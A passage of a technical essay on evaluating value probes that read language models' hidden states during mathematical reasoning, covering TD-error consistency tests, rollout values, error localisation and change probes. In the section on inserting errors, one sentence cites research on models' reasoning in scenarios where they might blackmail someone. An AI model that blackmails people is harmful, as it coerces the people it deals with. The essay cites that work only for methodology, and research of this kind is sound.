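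Missing steps could explain some of that gap, so they also trained networks on a single run of 1,000 steps that contained every relevant step. On a task with a running robot, the method that minimised TD errors had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39. The method that learned from total rewards had an average Bellman error of 2.76 and an average value error of 2.75. The first method's value errors were large but similar from one step to the next, so they cancelled in the Bellman error. The double-sampling problem did not affect these results because both the environment and the policy were deterministic.

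The Bellman error was more useful for comparing networks trained by the same method. On the expert policy's own data, its correlation with the value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for the method that minimised TD errors, and from 0.11 to 0.81 for fitted Q-evaluation. A tester can therefore trust the Bellman error somewhat more when comparing versions of one probe than when comparing a probe trained on final labels with one trained on TD errors.

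*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) defends the Bellman error as a way to choose between value functions. The paper proves that a small Bellman error limits the value error if the estimate is precise and the data cover every state and action often enough. The proof concerns the best possible policy, but the coverage condition shows why text is difficult. Even if every token in a 100-token prefix has a probability of 0.9, only about one answer in 38,000 begins with that prefix.

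For answers sampled from the policy itself, a result by Fujimoto and colleagues shows, without needing this coverage, that the value error at the prompt can't exceed the expected sum of the absolute Bellman errors along the answer, including the last step. But guaranteeing a value error below 0.05 over 1,000 tokens would require an average absolute Bellman error below 0.00005, and a tester would have to measure it just as precisely.

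### A pass doesn't show how much the probe knows

A perfect pass means that the sequence of forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, is a martingale. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) prove in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that this happens if and only if each forecast is the exact probability of the outcome given some body of information that only grows from one forecast to the next. That information need not include everything available to the forecaster.

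In the extreme case, a probe can pass consistency tests while ignoring the text. Suppose a policy answers 60 percent of a set of problems correctly and a probe outputs 0.6 at every token. The probe's TD errors are zero until the last step, where they are +0.4 for correct answers and −0.6 for wrong ones. These last-step errors average to zero across the set. The probe's expected movement is 0.24, equal to its starting uncertainty. It therefore passes the tests for drift, movement and the last step.

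We can find this probe's flaw by testing it on groups of answers that differ in a feature it ignores, but only if we think of those groups first. In the three-branch example, the true value after the error is 0.075, so the last TD error averages −0.525 among answers that contain the error.

The regression on the current prediction has the same weakness. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call a predictor Bellman calibrated if, among all states with the same predicted value, the reward plus the discounted next prediction averages to that value. They describe this as a minimal requirement and prove a limit on the value error that has two parts:

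value error ≤ C × (calibration error + lost information)

C depends on the discount and on how the states in the data compare with those the policy later visits. Lost information is the error of the best predictor that uses only the original predictions. For the constant probe, the calibration error is zero and the lost information is the standard deviation of the true values. If that is 0.2, the probe is typically wrong by 0.2, and rescaling its output can't reduce the error.

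Real predictors can also be consistent without being accurate. In forecasting experiments by He and colleagues, the fitted average squared error at a Martingale Score of zero was only slightly below 0.25, the error from always forecasting 50 percent.

Subhnil and colleagues probed the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden states to predict final correctness. The probe's average calibration error was only 0.024, but it still predicted at least 0.5 at the final step for 81 percent of the wrong answers that had become unrecoverable partway through. The padding error described earlier may partly explain these high predictions. But wrong answers were a minority of the data, so large errors on them hardly affected the overall calibration.

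### Other quantities are martingales too

The expected final amount of anything is a martingale, because averaging over the possible next tokens gives the current expectation. For example, suppose a model has written 100 tokens of an answer and is equally likely to find a shortcut that takes 200 more tokens or to work through cases for 1,000 more. The expected final length is 700 tokens. Once the model has chosen, it becomes 300 or 1,100, which still average 700. The expected *remaining* length isn't a martingale, because it falls by one with each token. Dividing the expected final length by the token limit gives a number between 0 and 1 that passes every consistency test that doesn't use the outcome.

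Adding the outcome rules out this particular predictor but not every predictor based on length. In the earlier example, answers with 10 steps succeed 80 percent of the time and answers with 40 steps succeed 40 percent of the time. Consider a probe that outputs

0.4 + 0.4 × P(the answer will be short)

Suppose a probe predicts success using only the expected length of the answer. Its predictions form a martingale that ends at 0.8 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones. These values match how often each kind succeeds, so the probe also passes the last step, where predictions are compared with outcomes. But if the model makes a mistake that doesn't affect the answer's length, the prediction won't change. Sampling continuations from just before and just after the mistake would reveal the problem, because their success rates estimate the value at those particular prefixes, while the comparison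 with outcomes only checks the probe on average.

A model's belief about its own answer can also be a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* uses the martingale property to guarantee that a model's distribution over possible answers converges, and treats the limit as the model's final belief. That belief can be wrong. For example, a probe that estimates the chance that the model will answer "12" could be perfectly consistent and end near 1 on a problem whose correct answer is 15.

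Reward models, which learn to score whole responses from human preferences, raise a similar issue. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that an ordinary reward model's scores in the middle of a response picked the better of two responses only 50 percent of the time. Adding two loss terms that push each score towards the expected final score raised this to 88.9 percent without reducing accuracy at the last token. The improved scores estimate a future preference score, not the chance of a correct answer.

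### Consistent for a different policy

A probe's values can also be right for a policy other than the one being tested. Suppose each branch in the three-branch example is a single token and the probe is exact at temperature 1. Halving the temperature changes the branch probabilities from 30, 50 and 20 percent to 23.7, 65.8 and 10.5 percent. If the values after each branch stayed the same, the average next value would be 0.628 instead of 0.6, so the same probe would have a Bellman error of +0.028 at the new temperature.

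If the tester mistakenly uses temperature-1 probabilities in the one-step check, the probe passes for a policy other than the one in use. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) makes the same point about Bayesian forecasts, which form a martingale under the distribution implied by the forecaster's prior but not necessarily under other distributions.

Training data from another policy can cause this problem. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained on data from noisier versions of the expert policy, the estimates from the method that minimised TD errors were typically closer to the value of the policy that generated the data than to the expert's.

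### A calibrated probe that fails

A probe that reads only the current hidden state can lose information about a clue, just as it can lose information about a problem's difficulty. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of success until a clue raises it to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.3, with equal probability. If the next token's hidden state no longer contains the clue, the probe predicts 0.9 or 0.3 at the clue and then returns to 0.6.

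This probe is calibrated at both tokens: 90 percent of the answers it scores at 0.9 succeed, as do 60 percent of those it scores at 0.6 one token later. But its prediction always falls by 0.3 after 0.9 and rises by 0.3 after 0.3. The average change is zero, so the drift test does not detect the problem, but regressing the change on the current prediction across these answers gives a slope of −1. If the prediction then stays at 0.6 until the outcome, the expected movement is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.42, which is 1.75 times the starting uncertainty.

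In Wilkinson and Ferro's terms, each forecast is right for the information behind it, but that information has shrunk. Training the probe on its own next prediction would remove the inconsistency by making the probe worse:

| | Before the clue | At the clue | One token later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.9 or 0.3 |
| Probe trained on final labels | 0.6 | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.6 |
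| Probe trained on its next prediction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The probe trained on its own next prediction is perfectly consistent here because its predictions don't depend on the clue. The probe trained on final labels is more accurate but fails the test.

A difference between values learned from final rewards and values learned from the next prediction can show that observations are missing relevant information. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) prove that the two agree if each observation contains everything relevant, and almost always differ in a broad class of problems where it doesn't. Their example is an agent that sees a blue or red square, walks down a uniform corridor, and must then turn up or down depending on the colour. For text, we can train both kinds of probe on the same hidden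 states and look for places where they disagree more than probes of the same kind do when trained from different random starts.

The comparison can miss lost information. In another of their examples, the agent sees two colours one after the other, and the right action depends on whether they match. The agent can't tell the right action from either colour alone, so the two sets of values agree. Adding almost any one-bit memory, even a random one, revealed a difference. A probe that reads earlier hidden states as well as the current one has such a memory without any special design.

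### Lost at one position or lost to the model

A transformer can use a clue that is missing from its current hidden state, because it can attend to earlier tokens and retrieve the clue later. If continuations sampled one token after the clue still succeed 90 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the clue, the model is still using it. If a probe that reads all the earlier states also stays at 0.9 or 0.3, the information was missing only from the current position.

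If a probe's value predictably returns to 0.6 after a favourable clue, the model forgetting the clue can't explain it, because the true value already accounts for the chance of forgetting. Suppose the model succeeds 90 percent of the time if it uses the clue and 60 percent of the time if it forgets it, and it forgets one time in three. The true value at the clue is then 0.8, not 0.9. It later rises to 0.9 or falls to 0.6, but the average change is zero, so a predictable change in the probe's value always counts against the probe.

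Failing a consistency test doesn't necessarily count against the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same states of the 8-billion-parameter model and compared their scores on pairs of wrong answers, one that had become unrecoverable partway through and one that had stayed recoverable. One probe gave the unrecoverable answer the higher score in 76 percent of pairs, and the other did so in only 40 percent. The probes differed in their labels, attention and weighting, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. But a tester who had tried only one probe could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the states contain.

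Stored features and rewards may not be enough to determine a probe's Bellman error. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) recounts Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's result that two environments can produce identical features and rewards but have different Bellman errors, because the features hide part of the state. With text, the tester can avoid this problem by keeping the full prefix.

### Combining the two results

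We can measure the probe's accuracy by averaging the squared difference between its predictions and the rollout values v. Sampling noise inflates this average, so we subtract the mean of v(1 − v)/(K − 1), where K is the number of continuations per prefix. This correction works even with K = 8 if there are many prefixes. The corrected error should be clearly lower than the error from predicting each problem's overall success rate at every token.

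| Consistent? | Accurate? | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The probe behaves like a value function at the step length tested | Compare its jumps with rollout values at errors and key steps |
| Yes | No | It ignores most of the text, predicts another quantity such as length, or fits another policy; or the test left out the outcome | Include the last step, confirm the sampling settings, and compare predictions with rollout values within each problem |
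| No | Yes | Small independent noise, or a slight drift that adds up over many tokens | Repeat the movement test with longer steps and measure the drift over whole answers |
| No | No | The current state has lost earlier information, or the training weights, discount or labels were wrong | Let the probe read earlier states, then retrain it on final labels without class weights or a discount |

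## Testing whether predictions jump at errors and key steps

A probe can pass the consistency tests just because its predictions hardly change. Testing whether they change in the right places requires a list of places where the true value changes and a measure of how closely the predictions track those changes. The list is hard to draw up because researchers use the word "error" for three different events.

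### What counts as an error

| Event | How to find it | What an accurate value probe does there |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | a person or a checking program reads the text | may hardly move, if the model will probably correct the mistake |
| Value drop | compare rollout values before and after the step | falls by the same amount |
| Unrecoverable step | check that rollout values stay near zero from there to the end | ends up near zero, though most of the fall may have come earlier |

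Suppose a model with a 0.8 chance of success writes 7 × 8 = 54, but rechecks its arithmetic and catches such errors 95 percent of the time. If an uncaught error always leads to failure, the chance of success after the error is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. An accurate probe's prediction should fall by only 0.04, so a tester who expected a large drop would wrongly conclude that the probe missed the error.

Ko and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-4B corrects itself while answering a competition problem. The estimated value fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, then rose to 0.80 once the model wrote "But wait" and began to fix its arithmetic. Neither drop occurred at the miscalculated number, 443. Of the 358 answers in which they flagged at least one drop, 32 percent still reached the correct result.

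An invalid step may also come too late to lower the value much, if the value is already near zero. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), resampling from just before a failure began led to a correct answer in some cases but not in others. The error label can also come too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may follow from a mistake several steps earlier. If a tester labels the visible inconsistency as the error, an accurate probe will seem to react before the error.

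Sometimes the value drop and the unrecoverable step coincide. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) plots failed answers by Qwen3-4B in which success was common from early prefixes, then fell sharply and stayed low. But the value often falls well before it reaches zero. Ko and colleagues compared their flagged drops with "critical tokens", an earlier term for tokens where the estimated value is zero and stays below 0.05 afterwards. When they resampled Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to grade-school problems, starting just before the first flagged drop gave 43 percent correct answers, while starting just before the critical token gave 12 percent. Both figures count answers without the relevant token as zero.

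### Some flagged drops are impossible

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) defines critical tokens differently, as those where a mistake almost always ruins the answer and the pretrained model is unusually uncertain. The uncertainty condition fits the limit given earlier, that writing a token with probability q can't change the value by more than 1 − q.

Ko and colleagues don't require the model to be uncertain about a token before they flag a drop in value there. In 48 percent of the drops they flagged for Qwen3-8B, the model had given the token a probability above 0.99. They call these drops "deterministic cliffs" and suggest that, as models get larger, their errors come less from unlucky sampling and more from near-certain choices. But a token that likely can lower the true value by less than 0.01, and flagging required an estimated drop of at least 0.18. These drops must therefore come from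 sampling noise or from a fault in how the continuations were run.

This gives a rough estimate of how many of the other flags are false. Near-certain tokens make up 69 percent of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers. If noise produces flags equally often at near-certain and uncertain tokens, about 0.48/0.69, or 69 percent, of that model's flags are false. The same calculation gives 33 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 12 percent for Llama-3.2-1B.

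Ko and colleagues drew new continuations around the first flagged drop in each wrong answer, and the results fit this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, the success rate fell from 60 percent before the flagged token to 23 percent after it. It fell less for Qwen3-8B on harder competition problems, from 45 to 34 percent, and for Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems, from 38 to 36 percent, but these two comparisons cover only nine and four answers, respectively.

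Noise may also explain why coarser measurements missed so many flagged tokens. When Ko and colleagues compared rollout values four tokens apart, they found 41 percent of the tokens they had flagged by comparing values at every token. At 32 tokens apart, they found 35 percent. They attribute the misses to quick recoveries, but real recoveries should hide many more drops as the gap widens. A chance error in one estimate disappears at the next token, so noise would cause nearly all of the loss at the first increase in spacing.

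It therefore makes sense to discard any flagged drop larger than 1 − q. This takes no extra sampling, since the token probabilities are already logged. New continuations can then confirm the remaining drops.

### Measuring a jump in log-odds

The log-odds of a probability V are log(V / (1 − V)). They are zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Taking logarithms of the odds rule described earlier gives an identity that Wang and colleagues apply to single tokens:

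log-odds after − log-odds before = log [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

The numerator is how often token a follows prefix s among continuations that succeed, and the denominator is the same frequency among those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the numerator equals π(a | s) · V(sa) / V(s), and the denominator equals π(a | s) · (1 − V(sa)) / (1 − V(s)). The token's own probability, π(a | s), cancels when we divide, so a rare token moves the log-odds only if it is more common in one group than in the other. The identity holds for a fixed policy with a reward of 0 or 1 and no discount, as long as V(s) is strictly between 0 and 1.

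In the three-branch example, the error appears in 2.5 percent of successful continuations and 46.25 percent of failed ones, so it changes the log-odds by log(0.054) = −2.92. The key step changes them by +2.54 and the neutral step by zero. The same evidence has very different effects on the probability, depending on where it starts:

| Value before the error | Value after a change of −2.92 in log-odds | Drop |
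|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.047 |

A fixed threshold in probability will therefore miss errors on problems that the model rarely solves. In 52.5 percent of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answers, the estimated value never reached 0.18, so Ko and colleagues could not have flagged any drop.

Changes in log-odds also add up across tokens. If each of the 50 tokens in a step contributes −0.058, the step lowers the log-odds as much as the error in the example, but no single token changes the value by more than about 0.015. Because a step can be harmful even when none of its tokens is harmful alone, a tester should measure jumps over whole steps as well as single tokens.

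Estimates of log-odds are poor when the probability is near 0 or 1. Going from one success in 128 to three raises the estimated log-odds by 1.1, even though the difference could easily be chance. The log-odds of the true value are also not a martingale. In the three-branch example, they rise by 0.18 on average, while the value itself has no drift. Log-odds are useful for comparing the sizes of jumps when the values are not extreme, but tests for drift should use probabilities.

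### Aligning answers on the events

The tester should choose the events before running the probe. Long answers contain many questionable steps, so someone who looks for an error near a drop in the probe's predicted value will usually find one. The tester can use one set of continuations to find candidate events and a second, independent set to measure the change in value at each. The list should include rises, drops, and steps where the second set shows little or no change.

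The next step is to line up the answers so that every event is at position zero, then average the changes in prediction just before and after it. This average needs a comparison because predictions may drift at that point in an answer even without an event. Each event can be paired with event-free steps from other answers that come after a similar number of tokens and start from a similar prediction. For unrecoverable steps, the comparison steps must also come from wrong answers, because even the true value falls on average in wrong answers.

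A regression then measures how much of each jump the probe follows:

predicted change = α + β · (rollout change) + error

With exact values on the right-hand side, a perfect probe has β = 1 and α = 0, and a probe whose predictions change by half of each true jump has β = 0.5. In the three-branch example, the probe whose predictions rise with progress but don't drop at mistakes has β = 0.4. Fitting rises and drops separately is more informative here, because it gives a slope of 1 for rises and 0 for drops.

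Noise in the rollout values pulls β towards zero. If true changes have a standard deviation of 0.1 near a value of 0.5, even a perfect probe gets a slope of about 0.72 with 128 continuations per prefix and only 0.14 with 8. Two independent sets of continuations, A and B, correct this:

β = Cov(predicted change, change in A) / Cov(change in B, change in A)

The noise in A is independent of the noise in B and of the predictions, so it drops out of both covariances on average.

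Reversing the regression, so that predicted changes explain rollout changes, estimates how much the value falls when the probe's prediction falls by, say, 0.1. Noise in the rollout values makes this slope less precise but doesn't bias it. A probe that follows every real jump but also fluctuates at random has a slope near 1 in the original regression and below 1 in the reversed one.

To measure lag, the tester can repeat the first regression using the predicted change over the next 10 tokens, then the next 50. If the slope is 0.2 at the event itself and 0.9 once the next 50 tokens are included, the probe registers most of the jump, but too late to identify the token that caused it. A probe that reacts before a confirmed drop also needs checking, because the event may be mislabelled or the probe may have access to later text. The value before an error already includes the chance of making it,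 so an accurate probe gives no extra warning.

Counting misses and false alarms requires a detection threshold, chosen on problems not used in the test. For example, the tester could count a detection when the prediction falls by at least 0.1 within 10 tokens of a confirmed drop. False alarms should be counted per answer, because real drops are rare. Suppose each answer has 500 tokens and one real drop. A probe that detects 80 percent of drops and gives a false alarm at 1 percent of tokens would average 0.8 correct detections and about five false alarms per answer, so only about 14 percent of its alarms would be real.

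Checking only whether predictions change in the right direction is a weaker test, but it can still expose serious failures. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that a PPO critic predicted a small rise at the false trigonometry claim that lowered the rollout value by 0.992.

### Inserting errors on purpose

Natural errors differ from correct steps in many ways besides being wrong. They tend to occur in hard problems, in long answers and after other errors. A tester can control for these differences by replacing the last step of a prefix with an incorrect one and comparing the probe's predictions for the two versions.

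An inserted error may have little effect on the final answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain of reasoning at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or random characters. The same model then continued from the edited text eight times. In most cases the models recovered almost completely. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones.

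Their main measure was whether at least five of the eight continuations succeeded, which can hide a moderate loss of value. For example, a prefix with a value of 0.8 passes 94 percent of the time, and one with a value of 0.7 still passes 81 percent. Every edited prefix therefore needs its own rollout value, estimated with enough continuations to measure the change. The length limit also needs to be generous, because irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than doubled the length of the reasoning, and a tight limit would count recoveries as failures.

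A paraphrase makes a natural control, because the text changes while the mathematics stays the same. It isn't always harmless, though. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase all the reasoning so far, accuracy fell. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which seem to help models correct themselves. It is safer to paraphrase only the step that the error would replace and to estimate the value of the paraphrased version too. The comparison is then between two differences:

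predicted value (error) − predicted value (paraphrase)

rollout value (error) − rollout value (paraphrase)

The predicted change in value across an edit should match the change estimated from rollouts. It need not average zero, because the tester chose the step and the Bellman relation applies to next steps sampled from the policy. The ordinary consistency tests apply again from the edited prefix onwards, because every prefix has a value, however unlikely the policy was to write it.

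Inserting an error that the model would be unlikely to write causes another problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the models might blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts had small, unstable effects on the outcome, while replacements that the model had generated at that point had much larger and more reliable effects. If an inserted error reads oddly, the model may correct it, so the value barely falls. Such prefixes are also rare in the probe's training data, so a wrong prediction on one reveals little about how the probe handles the model's own mistakes.

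Sampling the errors from the policy avoids both problems. From one prefix, the tester samples a few hundred candidate next steps, has a checker label them as valid or invalid, and estimates the value after several of each kind. With steps of about 100 tokens, 200 candidates take 20,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the 128,000 needed for 128 continuations of 1,000 tokens each. If the model makes a mistake at that point 3 percent of the time, about six of the 200 candidates will contain one. The tester can also use the full set of candidates to test consistency, since the average prediction after them should equal the prediction at the prefix.

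### A test on wrong answers by Qwen3

Subhnil and colleagues tested whether hidden states reveal the unrecoverable step. They sampled 144,000 answers from each of two Qwen3 models to 35,854 hard mathematics problems, and estimated rollout values along the wrong ones. For each step t of a wrong answer, they defined the best reachable value as the highest value at that step or any later step of the same answer:

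V*(t) = max of V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

This quantity can never rise from one step to the next. The unrecoverable step is the first at which it is 0.1 or lower. If there is no such step, or if it comes before the model has written anything, the answer belongs to another failure type.

| Failure type | Best reachable value | Share of wrong answers, 4B | Share, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0.1 or lower from the start | 56% | 53% |
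| Lost partway (a "PIT" in the study) | starts above 0.1, then falls to 0.1 or lower | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | above 0.1 to the end | 5% | 9% |

Because unrecoverable steps tend to come late, a rule that ignores the text and uses only the number of steps is a strong baseline. For an answer with L steps, this length rule predicts step f · (L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number. The researchers chose the fraction f on other problems to maximise the share of predictions within two steps of the reference.

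The pointer probe was their most direct attempt to beat this rule. It reads the hidden states of a finished answer and assigns each step a probability of being the unrecoverable one. Two other probes predict values, and a fixed rule uses those values to pick a step. The value probe, trained on rollout values, applies the definition above to pick the step. The final-label probe, trained on whether the answer was right, picks the step with the largest drop in predicted value.

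| Probe | Model | Within two steps | Length rule on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, trained without any of the test problems' answers, second reference set | 4B | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Final-label probe | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The pointer probe was less accurate than the length rule in all 10 training runs. This is weaker evidence than ten independent losses, because every run used the same 2,289 test answers and the gaps were small. In the five runs in the table, which gave rare failure types more weight in training, the probe's accuracy minus the rule's averaged −0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.6 to +1.4. In the other five, which weighted the failure types equally, the difference averaged −1.7 points. In each run, exactly one of the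 two methods was right on about a third of the answers. Always choosing the correct method when they differed would have given an accuracy of about 64 percent.

The average of five pointer probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) when the failure types had been weighted by their rarity in training. With equal weights, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been chance. The hidden states therefore probably contain some information about the unrecoverable step beyond the answer's length, but these probes extracted little of it.

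At 8B, as at 4B, the value probe had a larger mean absolute error per step (0.126) than predicting zero everywhere (0.109). This measure favors predicting zero, but the probe's poor localization also suggests that its values were inaccurate.

The unrecoverable step often isn't a large drop, because the best reachable value just before it was usually already low. These results therefore don't show that the probes miss large drops. If an answer's value goes from 0.6 to 0.15 and then to 0.08, the largest drop is at the first change but the unrecoverable step is at the second, so the largest-drop rule would pick the wrong step even with a perfect value function. The threshold rule can also miss the step when the probe is uncertain. If a probe can't distinguish a prefix of value 0 from one of value 0.4, and the two are equally common, it should predict 0.2 for both, which is above the threshold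 of 0.1.

### Lower confidence and reversed failure types

The confidence probe is the study's main predictor of whether the final answer is correct. In the 8B model, its predictions were 3.5 percentage points lower at the unrecoverable step than at the other steps of the same answers, mostly because of the step's position. Its predictions were only 0.5 points lower than at steps at a similar point in the answer (interval 0.4 to 0.6). In the 4B model, there was no detectable difference after matching for position, but that comparison used 682 answers instead of 7,277. Both comparisons concern the level of the prediction, so they don't show whether it fell at that step.

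The confidence probe missed some kinds of failure far more often than others. The table shows how often it still predicted at least 0.5 at the final step of a wrong answer.

| Failure type | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

Some of the gap between the last two types remained after the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty, answer position and starting value. Answers lost partway were still overlooked more often, by 12.5 points in the 8B model and 3.7 in the 4B model. Only the 8B result exceeded the 8 points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful effect.

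True values would put the types in the opposite order, because near misses still have a rollout value above 0.1 at the last evaluated prefix and answers lost partway don't. A perfect value function would therefore never score an answer lost partway above a near miss at that point. The confidence probe did so in 67 percent of pairs at 4B and, as mentioned earlier, 76 percent at 8B. The combined probe, which learned from a mixture of final labels and rollout values, did so in 36 percent of pairs at 4B and 40 percent at 8B. It was closer to the true order, as expected from its training target, but still far from perfect. The confidence probe may have failed because a model that settles firmly on a wrong answer has hidden states much like those of a model that settles on a right one.

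Two problems with the data limit these results. The first is the padding error described earlier, which shifted the reading positions by up to 512 tokens. The researchers didn't rerun the tests with corrected positions. The shift alone probably doesn't explain the failure to locate the unrecoverable step, because each step has at least 400 tokens and a prediction can be off by two steps and still count as correct. But the shift could easily blur a jump at a single step.

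The second problem is the small number of continuations. In the reference set for the 4B model, most prefixes had one greedy continuation and three random samples. If a prefix has a true value of 0.3, all three samples fail 34 percent of the time. Of the 815 reference answers that also appeared in the larger dataset, 84 received a different failure type there. The researchers think this noise matters more than the reading positions. Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would score against such labels, so we can't tell from the results how much of the failure is due to the probes.

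### A step that only later text can identify

The best reachable value depends on what the model writes next. Suppose two wrong answers share a prefix with value 0.05. In the first, the model later expresses doubt about its result, and the value climbs to 0.3 before falling again. In the second, the value stays low. The first answer becomes unrecoverable only after the value falls again, while the second was already unrecoverable at the shared prefix. A probe that reads only that prefix cannot distinguish the two cases, even with access to everything the model has computed so far.

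Subhnil and colleagues prove the general version. Some function of the prefix gives the best reachable value exactly if and only if

Var( V*(t) | prefix ) = 0

All the wrong answers that could follow the prefix must have the same best reachable value. When they don't, the best prediction under squared error is the average of those values, which here is between 0.05 and 0.3. A better training target or a larger probe can't remove the remaining error. Predicting the ordinary value doesn't have this limit, because that value is already an average over everything the model might write.

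The outcome can be uncertain even when the best reachable value is known. For example, if every later prefix has value 0.4 until the model picks an answer, the best reachable value is 0.4. The researchers didn't measure the variance, so they don't claim that it explains their results. It can't explain the pointer probe's results, because that probe reads the finished answer.

Value drops are a good choice for the main events in a test of a value probe, because a drop depends only on the prefixes just before and just after it. In principle, a probe that reads each prefix can track the drop.

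### Detecting invalid steps from hidden states

Several researchers have looked for the first invalid step instead. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) treat the hidden states of successive steps as a path and look for abnormal movement at the first error. They build a "teacher" that uses the correct labels even at test time, to measure how strong the signal could be. They then train a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's scores from hidden states alone.

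On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions with labelled errors, the student found the first error in 34 percent of cases and a linear probe in 24 percent. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens did better than both, at 46 percent. On PRM800K, another labelled mathematics dataset, token uncertainty did worst, at 44 percent, compared with 93 percent for the student and 69 percent for the linear probe.

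The student had a better AUROC than token uncertainty even on ProcessBench, 0.75 against 0.57. But the researchers counted every step after the first error as wrong, which favors any score that rises steadily through an answer. None of their baselines is based on position, so a fair test would add the length rule.

The student also failed to transfer between language models, with its AUROC falling from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59 when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one model and tested it on another. The student reads the whole answer before scoring any step, so its scores can't be used directly in a test of token-by-token consistency.

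A low score early in an answer does not necessarily mark an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), hidden states from the first reasoning step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.787, about as well as the full answer did. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers was widest at the first step, at 0.41. For Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the answer. Neither pattern requires a jump at a particular mistake, since the 3B pattern could come entirely from some questions being harder than others, and the 7B pattern could come from many small changes in value.

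*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses "recovering" in yet another sense. A hidden state is recovering if copying it into a run that answers the question immediately makes that run correct. Linear probes identified such states with an average AUROC of 0.84 on a Llama model and 0.80 on a Qwen model. This shows that one state can contain enough information for a correct answer, even when the reasoning it came from ended in a wrong one. Testing whether the model would use that information if it kept writing requires sampling continuations.

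## Probes trained to predict the change in value itself

We can train a probe to predict the change in value directly from the hidden states at a single step, instead of subtracting one value prediction from the next. I'll call this a change probe.

The main reason to train a probe to predict the change in value directly is that subtracting one value prediction from another adds noise. If each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger than most true changes. A change probe also can't score well just by detecting which questions are easy, because true changes average to zero however hard the question is.

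However, a change probe needs more information in the hidden state than a value probe does. In the three-branch example, the key step raises the value from 0.6 to 0.95. Suppose that for each step that reaches 0.95 this way, nine others start at 0.95 and stay there. If the hidden state reflects only the current value, a change probe can't distinguish the ten steps, and the best it can do is output their average change, 0.035, for each. Subtracting exact value predictions would correctly give 0.35 for the first step and zero for the rest. A change probe can match this only if the state after a step still contains the earlier value, or the change itself.

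### Training on changes between paragraphs

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* had already found a component in Llama 3 70B whose activity correlated with TD errors at 0.58 in a simple game. Xu and colleagues looked for a similar signal in mathematical reasoning. They split each response into paragraphs, estimated the value at each paragraph boundary from rollouts, and used the actual reward as the value at the end. The target for each paragraph was the value after it minus the value before it.

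Xu and colleagues' probe is a network with 32 hidden units, compared with 1,024 in their value probe. It reads the average hidden state over a paragraph's tokens and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target. They trained and evaluated it only on paragraphs in which the estimated value changed by more than 0.3.

They also tried other thresholds with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and estimated changes, averaged over all layers and three training runs. This correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers and is 1 when the orders match exactly.

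| Smallest change kept | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 0.281 |
| 0.2 | 0.267 |
| 0.1 | 0.152 |

An average correlation of 0.281 across layers is modest. If rises and falls are equally common, a probe that guessed only the direction of each change would score about the same by being right 66 percent of the time. The best layers must do better than this average.

### Large changes are easier to predict

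The threshold makes sense because small changes in rollout values can be mostly noise. With 8 continuations per prefix, a step that leaves the true value at 0.5 has a 21 percent chance of passing the 0.3 threshold, while with 128 continuations it almost never passes. But noise in the targets doesn't bias a probe trained on squared error, so the probe could have learned from every paragraph.

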